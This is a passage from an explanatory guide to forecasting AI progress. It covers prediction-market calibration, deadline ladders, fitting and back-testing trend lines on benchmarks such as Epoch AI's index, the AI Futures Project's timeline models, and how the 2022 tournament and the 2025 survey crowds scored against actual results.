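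| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 81% | 2% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.36 | 76% | 5% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 73% | 7% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 76% | 5% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% | 11% |

Political markets are the worst case, and the only category where prices are badly compressed toward 50 cents at nearly every horizon. A week before settlement their slope is 1.83, so a 70-cent price implies a probability of about 83 percent. A check that doesn't rely on the formula gives a similar result, with political contracts priced at 75 cents paying out about 89 percent of the time and weather contracts at the same price about 69 percent. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents.

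Political trades of more than 100 contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single contracts. Waiting time doesn't explain the difference, because the larger trades typically took place closer to settlement. The study suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions may hold prices near the middle, but its data can't confirm this.

The sports row is evidence that interest doesn't remove the whole bias. Kalshi opened its sports markets in early 2025, after it began paying interest on positions in October 2024, yet the slope for distant sports contracts is as high as in politics. Most of those contracts probably had less than a year to run, so the cost of waiting would have been small even without interest.

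The table has no separate row for AI. A contract on whether Congress passes an AI law probably behaves like other politics contracts, but it isn't obvious which row suits a contract on a benchmark score. The average slope across the Kalshi groups with a month or more left is 1.32, which corrects a price of 70 cents to a probability of 75 percent, and 10 cents to 5 percent. That correction is uncertain, because about half the variation in slopes between groups looks like estimation noise. The study also excludes prices below 5 cents.

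A slope already includes any effect of waiting on the trades it was estimated from, so subtracting a further amount for time value would count that effect twice. For contracts with several years left, the time-value band is the better guide because the last slope group combines everything over a month.

### Whether and when

Many AI contracts have a deadline, such as "released by June 30", so their prices combine the chance that something happens with the chance that it happens in time. Exchanges often list the same question with several deadlines, a set that Fan and colleagues call a deadline ladder. Comparing prices across the whole ladder separates these two chances.

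In mid-August, Polymarket's prices implied a 59 percent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 15 and about a 72 percent chance by September 30. The difference gives about a 13 percent chance of a release in the second half of September, which leaves about 28 percent for later or never. If a release came by September 30, the implied chance that it came by September 15 was 59/72, or about 82 percent.

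Fan and colleagues use the contracts on an American strike on Iran. These are three of the prices on February 21, 2026, a week before the strike:

| Deadline | Price | Chance of a strike since the previous deadline | Implied chance per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 20 cents | 20% | 3.1% |
| March 31 | 63 cents | 43% | 2.5% |
| December 31 | 75 cents | 12% | 0.14% |

The last column is the chance that the event happens on a given day if it hasn't happened yet, assuming that chance is constant between deadlines. On the same assumption, the chance of a strike having happened reached 50 percent around March 19. Traders were fairly sure there would be a strike but expected it almost three weeks too late.

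Implied dates were often late for other geopolitical events too. Fan and colleagues looked at prices one day before each of 50 events was first reported, and took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the date traders expected. For 42 events, that date fell a median of 18 days after the event. For the other 8, no deadline had reached 50 cents.

They also scored 282 ladders by the logarithm of the probability each one gave to what happened. Prices had 28 percent less error on whether an event would happen than a forecast based on how often such events occur. On when it would happen, prices had only 9 percent less error than a forecast that spread the chance evenly over the days, with an uncertainty range of minus 7 to 26 percent. Nearly all the timing information came on days when prices already put the event at 50 percent or more. Even then, traders could be badly wrong. On January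 14, the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, but it paid nothing.

Short-term warnings from ladders were still right more often than those from single contracts. When Fan and colleagues used 50 percent as the threshold for warning that an event would happen within a week, 44.5 percent of the warnings from whole ladders were right, compared with 24.1 percent from single contracts. Single contracts caught 43.5 percent of the events and ladders caught 18.8 percent, because single-contract prices also included the chance of an event after that week.

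To check a ladder for consistency:

1. Confirm that every contract uses the same rules and differs only in its deadline.
2. Sort the contracts by deadline. A later deadline should never be cheaper than an earlier one.
3. If it is, see whether the quotes allow a sure profit. With Yes at 27 cents for December and No at 70 cents for June, buying both costs 97 cents and pays at least a dollar.
4. If the gap is within the spread, replace the two prices with their average.
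5. Work out the chance per day between deadlines. A sudden jump with no scheduled event behind it often means that one price is stale.

Real ladders rarely fail the second step. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline priced more than 2 cents below an earlier one on 0.6 percent of the days they examined.

A consistent ladder can still be wrong, because the time-value band widens with each deadline. Suppose an exchange pays no interest, money earns 4 percent a year elsewhere, and an AI milestone is listed at 3 cents for one year, 7 for two, 17 for five and 32 for ten. All four prices lie inside the band for an event with zero probability, even though together they look like a sensible distribution over dates. Before reading a date off such a ladder, it helps to calculate the band for each deadline and discard any price that falls inside the band for an impossible event.

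### Forecasts that nobody scores for years

Platforms without trading avoid the time-value band because no money is tied up, but their forecasters gain almost nothing by revising an estimate. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that people improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, and that long questions allow few such cycles. Metaculus's scoring has also encouraged people to forecast many questions, which leaves less time for each. A forecaster with limited time has more to gain from ten questions that settle this month than from one that settles in 2040.

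Scores can also mislead for decades. The essay's example is a world catastrophe with a 2 percent chance each year. A forecaster who always answers 2 percent is right, but one who always answers zero scores slightly better in every year without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so the forecaster who ignored the risk finishes ahead in about two out of three such periods.

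Some AI outcomes would also make money less valuable to the traders betting on them. A forecaster asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to answer No, because the prize would hardly matter if the answer were Yes. Suppose a trader thinks such an event is 40 percent likely, and a dollar would be worth half as much to them afterwards. A Yes contract that pays $1 is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to them. Each dollar they keep is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6, or 0.8. Their break-even price is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 cents, even before any discount for waiting. This effect lowers the price, while the time-value band allows prices of unlikely events to stay too high, so there is no single correction for a contract on transformative AI.

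### What anyone can test at long range

Trend models aren't distorted by tied-up money or rewards, but they too have almost no long-range track record. Eight years of data allow eight separate one-year tests but only one five-year test, and structural models of AGI can't be properly scored until AGI arrives or their predicted dates pass. Accuracy one year ahead is weak evidence of accuracy ten years ahead, because a small error in a growth rate compounds.

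There is little evidence that human forecasters have skill at that range. The essay quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. It also cites a 2023 study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. But a forecaster who gave 8 percent to every question in a set where 8 percent came true would score 0.074. Without a similar baseline for the study's own questions, its score may reflect only the tendency of slow-moving variables to stay as they are.

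Some checks are possible before the final date. A ladder reaching to 2035 can be scored on its 2027 and 2028 contracts once they settle. Someone can also ask forecasters to predict what a platform's median will be in a year. That question settles in a year and rewards people for anticipating news, though a group can predict its own future opinion well and still be wrong about the event.

A sound forecast shouldn't keep moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. Between 2020 and 2025, Metaculus's median date for its harder AGI question moved roughly four decades earlier. Forecasters may have been slow to react, or AI progress may have repeatedly surprised them. One question isn't enough to tell which, but the same pattern across many unrelated questions would suggest slow reactions.

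Researchers will also be able to test how interest affects long-dated prices. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market lasting more than about a year and a half had both opened and settled since Kalshi and Polymarket began paying interest. Kalshi had been paying it for two years in October 2026, so the first direct comparisons for two-year contracts are now becoming possible. Those for five-year contracts won't be possible until after October 2029.

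## Building and testing a trend model

Trend models have no long-range record either, but anyone can test one over a year or two with data that already exist. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a measurement whose definition stays the same.
2. List the best score to date, by release date.
3. Transform the scores so that steady progress makes a straight line.
4. Decide how far back to fit.
5. Fit the line.
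6. Put a spread around the forecast, allowing for doubt about the slope and for the delay before a new model gets a score.
7. Back-test the model by repeating the procedure from earlier dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

### Preparing the scores

Small changes in how people run a test can affect scores more than a year of progress does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a few simple tools, solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best public entry built on the same model solved 62.2 percent. A series that begins with simple set-ups and ends with elaborate ones will rise even if the models don't improve, so it is safest to take every score from one source that runs each model the same way.

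A model belongs on the list of records if no earlier model scored higher. Companies regularly release small, cheap models, which would lower an average. In the table behind Epoch AI's index, for example, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 146.3 twelve days after GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.6.

The logarithm is the usual transformation for a quantity with no upper limit, such as revenue or computing power, because it turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Each year therefore adds ln 4.1, or 1.41, to the logarithm of revenue. The logarithm of $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, is 8.5 higher than that of $20 billion, so the line reaches it in six years, at the end of 2031. The project gives this method some weight but points out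 that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

A percentage can't pass 100, so a straight line through raw scores must eventually fail. The standard fix is to fit the line to the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the best model scores 20 percent on a benchmark, and 45 percent a year later. The log-odds are −1.39 and −0.20, a gain of 1.19. If they rise by the same amount the next year, they reach 0.98. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds, converts that to a score of 73 percent.

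| Year | Line through log-odds | Line through raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 97% | 120% |

The log-odds forecast is above the straight line in year 2 and below it in year 3. Most benchmarks have a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, so scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Two corrections are often necessary. Guessing on a four-option test gives an average score of 25 percent, so a score s should first be converted to (s − 0.25) / 0.75. If some of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model can't reach 100 percent. If that lowers the ceiling to 95 percent, the year-3 forecast above drops from 90 to 87 percent.

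Very low scores can also mislead a trend model. Going from 1 to 2 percent is about the same gain in log-odds as going from 33 to 50 percent, but it may come from one lucky answer. A forecast that rests on two or three scores under 5 percent isn't very reliable.

Log-odds aren't always the best choice. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts models' missing benchmark scores, compares log-odds with raw scores, logarithms and square roots, among others. With a handful of records, it is reasonable to try two transformations and see whether the forecast changes.

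### Fitting a line and its spread

The Epoch index has no maximum and its scale is meant to be linear, so it needs no transformation. Suppose someone on June 30, 2026 wanted to forecast the record at the end of the year, using only the previous 12 months. The table lists eight records in that period, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Least squares, the usual method, finds the line with the smallest total of squared distances from the points:

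record = 155.9 + 16.7 × (years since January 10, 2026)

This gives 172.1 on December 31. The average date of the eight records is January 10, and the points lie about 1.0 from the line. The slope has a standard error (its typical estimation error) of 1.3 points a year. The textbook spread for a forecast combines the scatter, the uncertainty in the line's level and the uncertainty in the slope:

spread² = scatter² + scatter² / n + (slope error × years from the middle of the data)²

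With n = 8 records and 0.97 years, the spread is 1.6 points. The slope term matters more as the forecast date moves further away.

According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), independent verification of a new model's score lags its release by weeks to months. If a question counts only scores published by December 31, a two-month lag excludes models released after October. Allowing for a lag of zero to two months lowers the central forecast by 1.4 points, to 170.7, and widens the spread to 1.8.

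With those numbers, the chance of a record of 175 or more is about 1 percent. That estimate is too confident, and a back-test shows by how much.

### Testing the line on past dates

This table shows back-tests of year-ahead forecasts of the Epoch record under two rules for the *fitting window* (how far back the data go). One rule uses every record since GPT-4 in March 2023, and the other uses only records from the previous 12 months.

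| Forecast made | For | All records since March 2023 | Previous 12 months | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2024 | June 30, 2025 | 131.0 | 141.8 | 147.5 |
| December 31, 2024 | December 31, 2025 | 145.5 | 163.8 | 155.1 |
| June 30, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | 158.2 | 163.4 | 162.5 |

The 12-month window missed by 5 points on average and the longer window by 10. Forecasting no progress would have missed by 15, so both were useful.

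The longer window's forecasts were too low every time because they mixed the slow progress of 2023 with the faster progress that followed. The 12-month window reacted quickly, but in December 2024 it overreacted. That window included four ordinary models and the first two reasoning models, and the fitted line represented the jump between the two kinds as steady growth of 21 points a year. The data lay only about 1.2 points from that line, yet the forecast was off by 8.8 points. A close fit to past data is therefore poor evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

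If errors grow in proportion to time, the 12-month rule's typical error of 6 points a year ahead becomes 3 points at six months. Using that instead of the textbook spread raises the chance of a 2026 record of 175 or more from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. Even the 9 percent is rough, because it rests on only three tests, two of which span the same event. The line has held up well so far. It gives 166.7 for September 3, the day GPT-6 Astra launched, and Astra scored 166.

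The test is also slightly too easy. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, which can change older models' values, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had somewhat different numbers.

A window should normally be at least as long as the forecast period and hold five or six records. It can reasonably start at a known change in how companies build models if the forecaster would have chosen that date without seeing the answer. If two sensible windows give very different forecasts, the forecast's spread should cover both.

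Pimpale and colleagues ran a larger back-test on percentage benchmarks. They took 38 models and six benchmarks, divided the models into four groups by release date, and forecast each later group from the earlier ones. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which amounts to a line through log-odds. Some of their methods went straight from an input to the benchmark score. Others first forecast a general measure of ability, then converted that into a score. These are the typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points:

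| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through a combined score from other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date did better than computing power on both indirect routes, which is convenient because release dates are public and companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Each group had few record-setting models, so the smaller differences in the table probably don't mean much.

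A forecast made in early 2025 by the Arena route put SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 at 54 percent for models with simple tools and 87 percent for the best set-ups. The leader that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored about 81 percent. The forecast for the best set-ups was about 6 points too high, within the 9.5-point error from the back-test.

### How trend models fail

Trend models most often fail because the benchmark saturates. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. One sign of saturation is that nearly all the remaining errors are on broken or ambiguous questions, and another is that margins of error grow very large. For example, in early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's *time horizon*, the length of software task it completes half the time, at about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,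 as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Question-level data allows a more direct check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three most capable models of the previous half-year all answered it correctly. If most of a benchmark's questions are saturated, the trend is about to flatten regardless of AI progress, and it is time to switch to a harder test.

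A change of slope is harder to recognise, because a single strong model looks the same as the start of a faster trend. In November 2026 METR published an index of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index's yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, a factor of 1.9 with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

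dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models. A one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well. For a forecast, that distinction matters a lot. A jump adds its points once, while a steeper slope adds more every year.

The public record on Epoch's index sped up much less. It rose at 14.4 points a year in the 12 months to June 2025 and 16.7 in the next 12, a difference within the margin of error. METR's data cover one company and include models that the public couldn't use, so both findings can be right. Someone forecasting public scores should rely mainly on the public series and raise the upper end of the forecast range somewhat.

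Training aimed at a test makes scores rise faster than ability. A sign of this is a model that does far better on one well-known benchmark than on similar ones, especially private ones. This check only catches large gaps. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* found that, across 34 models, a model's score on SWE-bench Verified predicted its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only to within about 16 points either way.

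If old models' scores change without explanation, the test has probably changed. New questions, a different time limit or a corrected answer key all make new scores incomparable with old ones. The only way to get a consistent series is to start again with scores from the new version, which often means having too little data for the first year.

### Combined indices

A combined index gets around saturation because harder tests can take over from easier ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method on which Epoch bases its index. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then look for the values that best fit this formula:

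score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, a model with C = 1.6 should score 31 percent. GPT-5, with their value of C = 2.65, should score 79 percent.

The method can place models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks, as long as some models' scores link those benchmarks. For example, it can compare model A, which took an easy test and a medium one, with model B, which took the medium test and a hard one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since only differences between C and D affect the formula, they had to fix the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch's index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

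The formula also explains why the log-odds line works. If capability rises steadily, the log-odds on any one benchmark rise steadily at α times that rate. Ho and colleagues found that the record rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark with α = 2, that adds 1.1 to the log-odds each year, close to the 1.19 in the example where the score rose from 20 to 45 percent.

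They also tested a forecast made at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year. The error may have been more than slight, because they also found a break in the trend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecaster who relied on the older pace would have been about a third of a unit too low after a year, roughly the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated a similar change on its own scale, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

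Finding a break after the fact is much easier than spotting one as it happens. Ho and colleagues made artificial data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and with moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. But on artificial data with no change, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as a new training method, rather than to double the slope.

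An index has its own weaknesses. One number can't describe a model that is excellent at code and mediocre at images. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high, since no model has done well on them yet. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Epoch takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across all settings, so a model tested in more settings has more chances of a good result.

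### Forecasting a milestone nobody measures

No benchmark measures whether a company could replace its researchers with AI. A structural model forecasts when that will become possible by connecting it to things people do measure. The best-known one for AGI comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

The December 2025 version has three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The model uses METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the task length that corresponds to this milestone to estimate the *effective compute* required, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, given forecasts of computing power and staff, and how much AI speeds up the coding.

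The second stage runs to a *superhuman AI researcher*, good enough for the company to do without human researchers altogether. Here the key quantity is *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The third covers what happens once AI improves itself without human help. In both, software efficiency S grows according to:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once software is 10 times as efficient, improving it at the same rate takes 3.2 times the effort if β is 0.5 and 100 times the effort if β is 2. Progress accelerates only if taste improves fast enough to more than offset the extra effort required.

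By the project's own account, only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Some of these guesses strongly affect the forecast, such as whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. The December version forecast the automated coder for 2032 with the project's median parameters, and for 2042 when doublings were set to be equally hard.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduced the model's 33 parameters to 8 and made deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development was late 2032. In METR's sensitivity analysis, a higher β and slower automation delayed that date the most, while the other parameters had modest effects. The result is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation because both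 models rely on much the same assumptions about computing power and software progress.

### How the dates moved

The project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its April 2025 model forecast full coding automation in 2027 to 2028. The December 2025 version pushed this back by three to five years, mostly because the team changed how it modelled AI's effect on research, not because of new data.

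*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from a judgment call to cut the required task length from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other anchors, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

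METR then published its report on Anthropic, in which it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, which means a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

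Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded on November 10 with several methods for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how automated Anthropic's research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Existing structural model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

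All of them now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

The February date deserves the least weight. The team got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's parameters, that leaves fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs, so the result depends on combinations of guesses that the team had considered unlikely three months earlier. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. The team has possible explanations for the original miss but couldn't settle on one. The simple extrapolations don't depend on a model that has just failed a test.

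### Where judgment enters

Critics of structural models mostly object to the links between stages. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but grew uncomfortable with how people used them. METR's evidence is about automating AI research. Getting from there to AI that outperforms experts in every field may require data that only the outside world can provide, but the AI Futures model treats that step as one more research milestone. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but experiments are a separate use.

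This seems the strongest objection to the forecast for top-expert AI, but it is much weaker against the forecast for AI researchers. Someone who accepts both of his points could still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the benchmarks that supply data for trend models. He compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must exist because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. A constant gap would delay the milestone without changing the slope, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

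Forecasters also apply judgment after the model has run. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's own parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he published mid-2032 instead, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. This is sensible, and he had been glad of a similar adjustment to the earlier version. But it means the published date is a person's forecast informed by a model, so averaging it with a crowd forecast may count some of the same opinions twice.

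Anyone who disagrees with a guess in a structural model can change it and get a new date. Structural models also make intermediate predictions that people can check long before the milestone. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 percent. By November the same project judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Benchmarks were behind the scenario while AI's contribution to research was ahead of it, which suggests that the scenario's link between the two was wrong. The AI Futures model depends on the same kind of link.

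## How crowds and simple trends have scored on AI questions

Three sets of crowd forecasts about AI have been publicly compared with what happened: a 2022 tournament, an online survey that opened in December 2024, and the AI questions on Metaculus. The samples are small, and only the tournament's organisers also compared the forecasters with a simple trend.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some superforecasters and the others experts in the subjects covered. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed.

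By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
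| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single test, which favors the experts by a factor of about three. Neither group forecast the olympiad result well.

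Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

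The organisers also scored two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend.

That is the best direct comparison between people and trend lines, but it is weak evidence about AI because the institute's summary pools all 38 questions. Many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suit simple formulas. A forecast of "no change" must have done terribly on the four results in the table. The trend's accuracy depends heavily on when the line was drawn, and MATH is a good example.

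In the summer of 2022, while the tournament was under way, Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the record a year later at 69.6 percent. These are the forecasts that someone would have got for the end of 2024 by fitting a line to the log-odds of the records known at each date:

| Line drawn in | Records used | Forecast for end of 2024 |
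|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before Minerva | about 7% for a year | 7% |
| July 2022 | 7%, then 50.3% | over 99% |
| July 2023 | 50.3%, then 69.6% | 89% |

The actual best accuracy on the MATH dataset was 94.8 percent, which resolved the Metaculus question Barnett posed in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The tournament's AI experts had a median forecast of 80 percent for 2024, which was more accurate than the trend line drawn before Minerva but less accurate than the one drawn just after it. The 95th percentile of the superforecasters' first-round forecasts was 55 percent, which Minerva nearly reached within weeks.

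A trend line through one or two points is a weak baseline. On a year-old benchmark, a narrow forecast range isn't justified, whether it comes from the tournament's crowd or from a trend.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so few other crowds would have been as inclined to expect fast progress.

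Respondents forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting records below include its scores. A score of 1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, matches a strong human solution. The last column shows the share of respondents whose 80 percent range contained the result.

| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held the result |
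|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks measured in percent, the crowd's median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while assuming no change would have missed by 30. Pimpale and colleagues tested trend models on different benchmarks and dates, and the models that used release dates typically missed by 8 to 13 points. A good crowd and a good trend line therefore look about equally accurate here. A fair test would compare them on the same questions, but nobody ran the trend models on these five.

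The respondents' ranges were also about the right width. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81 percent of them contained the result. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because all the ranges for a benchmark are checked against the same outcome, and there were only five outcomes.

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent, but some of that accuracy was luck. According to the AI Futures Project, about a third of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered before o3 raised the record from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The early group's median was well below the eventual result and the later group's was somewhat above it, so pooling the forecasts largely cancelled the errors.

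The 24 percent also came from OpenAI's own testing, while the organisers settled the question on Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best score was closer to 18.7 percent. Anyone who extended the trend from 24 percent therefore started from a score that wasn't comparable with the ones used to settle the question.

The worst miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left and found two likely causes. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny. A plain trend line would probably have helped in both cases.

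The forecasters' overestimate of SWE-bench Verified scores is harder to explain. They argued, sensibly, that scores usually climb quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of the curve, and that labs were training hard for this test. The models Epoch AI tested had also solved 87 percent of the problems between them, but no single model had solved that many by December.

Epoch AI first published the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the result to 72.6 percent, which doubled the forecast's error. The test's operators had also changed most of the tasks in July, so the starting and final scores aren't quite comparable.

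### Why a trend would have missed revenue too

The respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7 percent of the respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result, the lowest share in the survey.

Some of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40 percent of the gap.

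The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents said they were extending growth of two to three times a year, which from $6.4 billion gives $12.8 to $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had heard of growth of three to four times a year. Even that gives at most $25.6 billion, and revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8.

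A trend line through the logarithm of revenue assumes a constant growth factor, so even with good data its forecasts are too low when growth speeds up. The respondents' forecasts were much like a trend model's and were too low for the same reason. To do better, they would have needed a reason to expect faster growth, or at least a wider range on the high side. Cotra seems to have learned to leave more room for high outcomes. Her forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion.

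Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but this probably had little effect on their forecasts. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the total, and 22 were too vague to tell. The survey's starting figure was annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have produced an annualised figure, as intended.

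### Company decisions and public opinion

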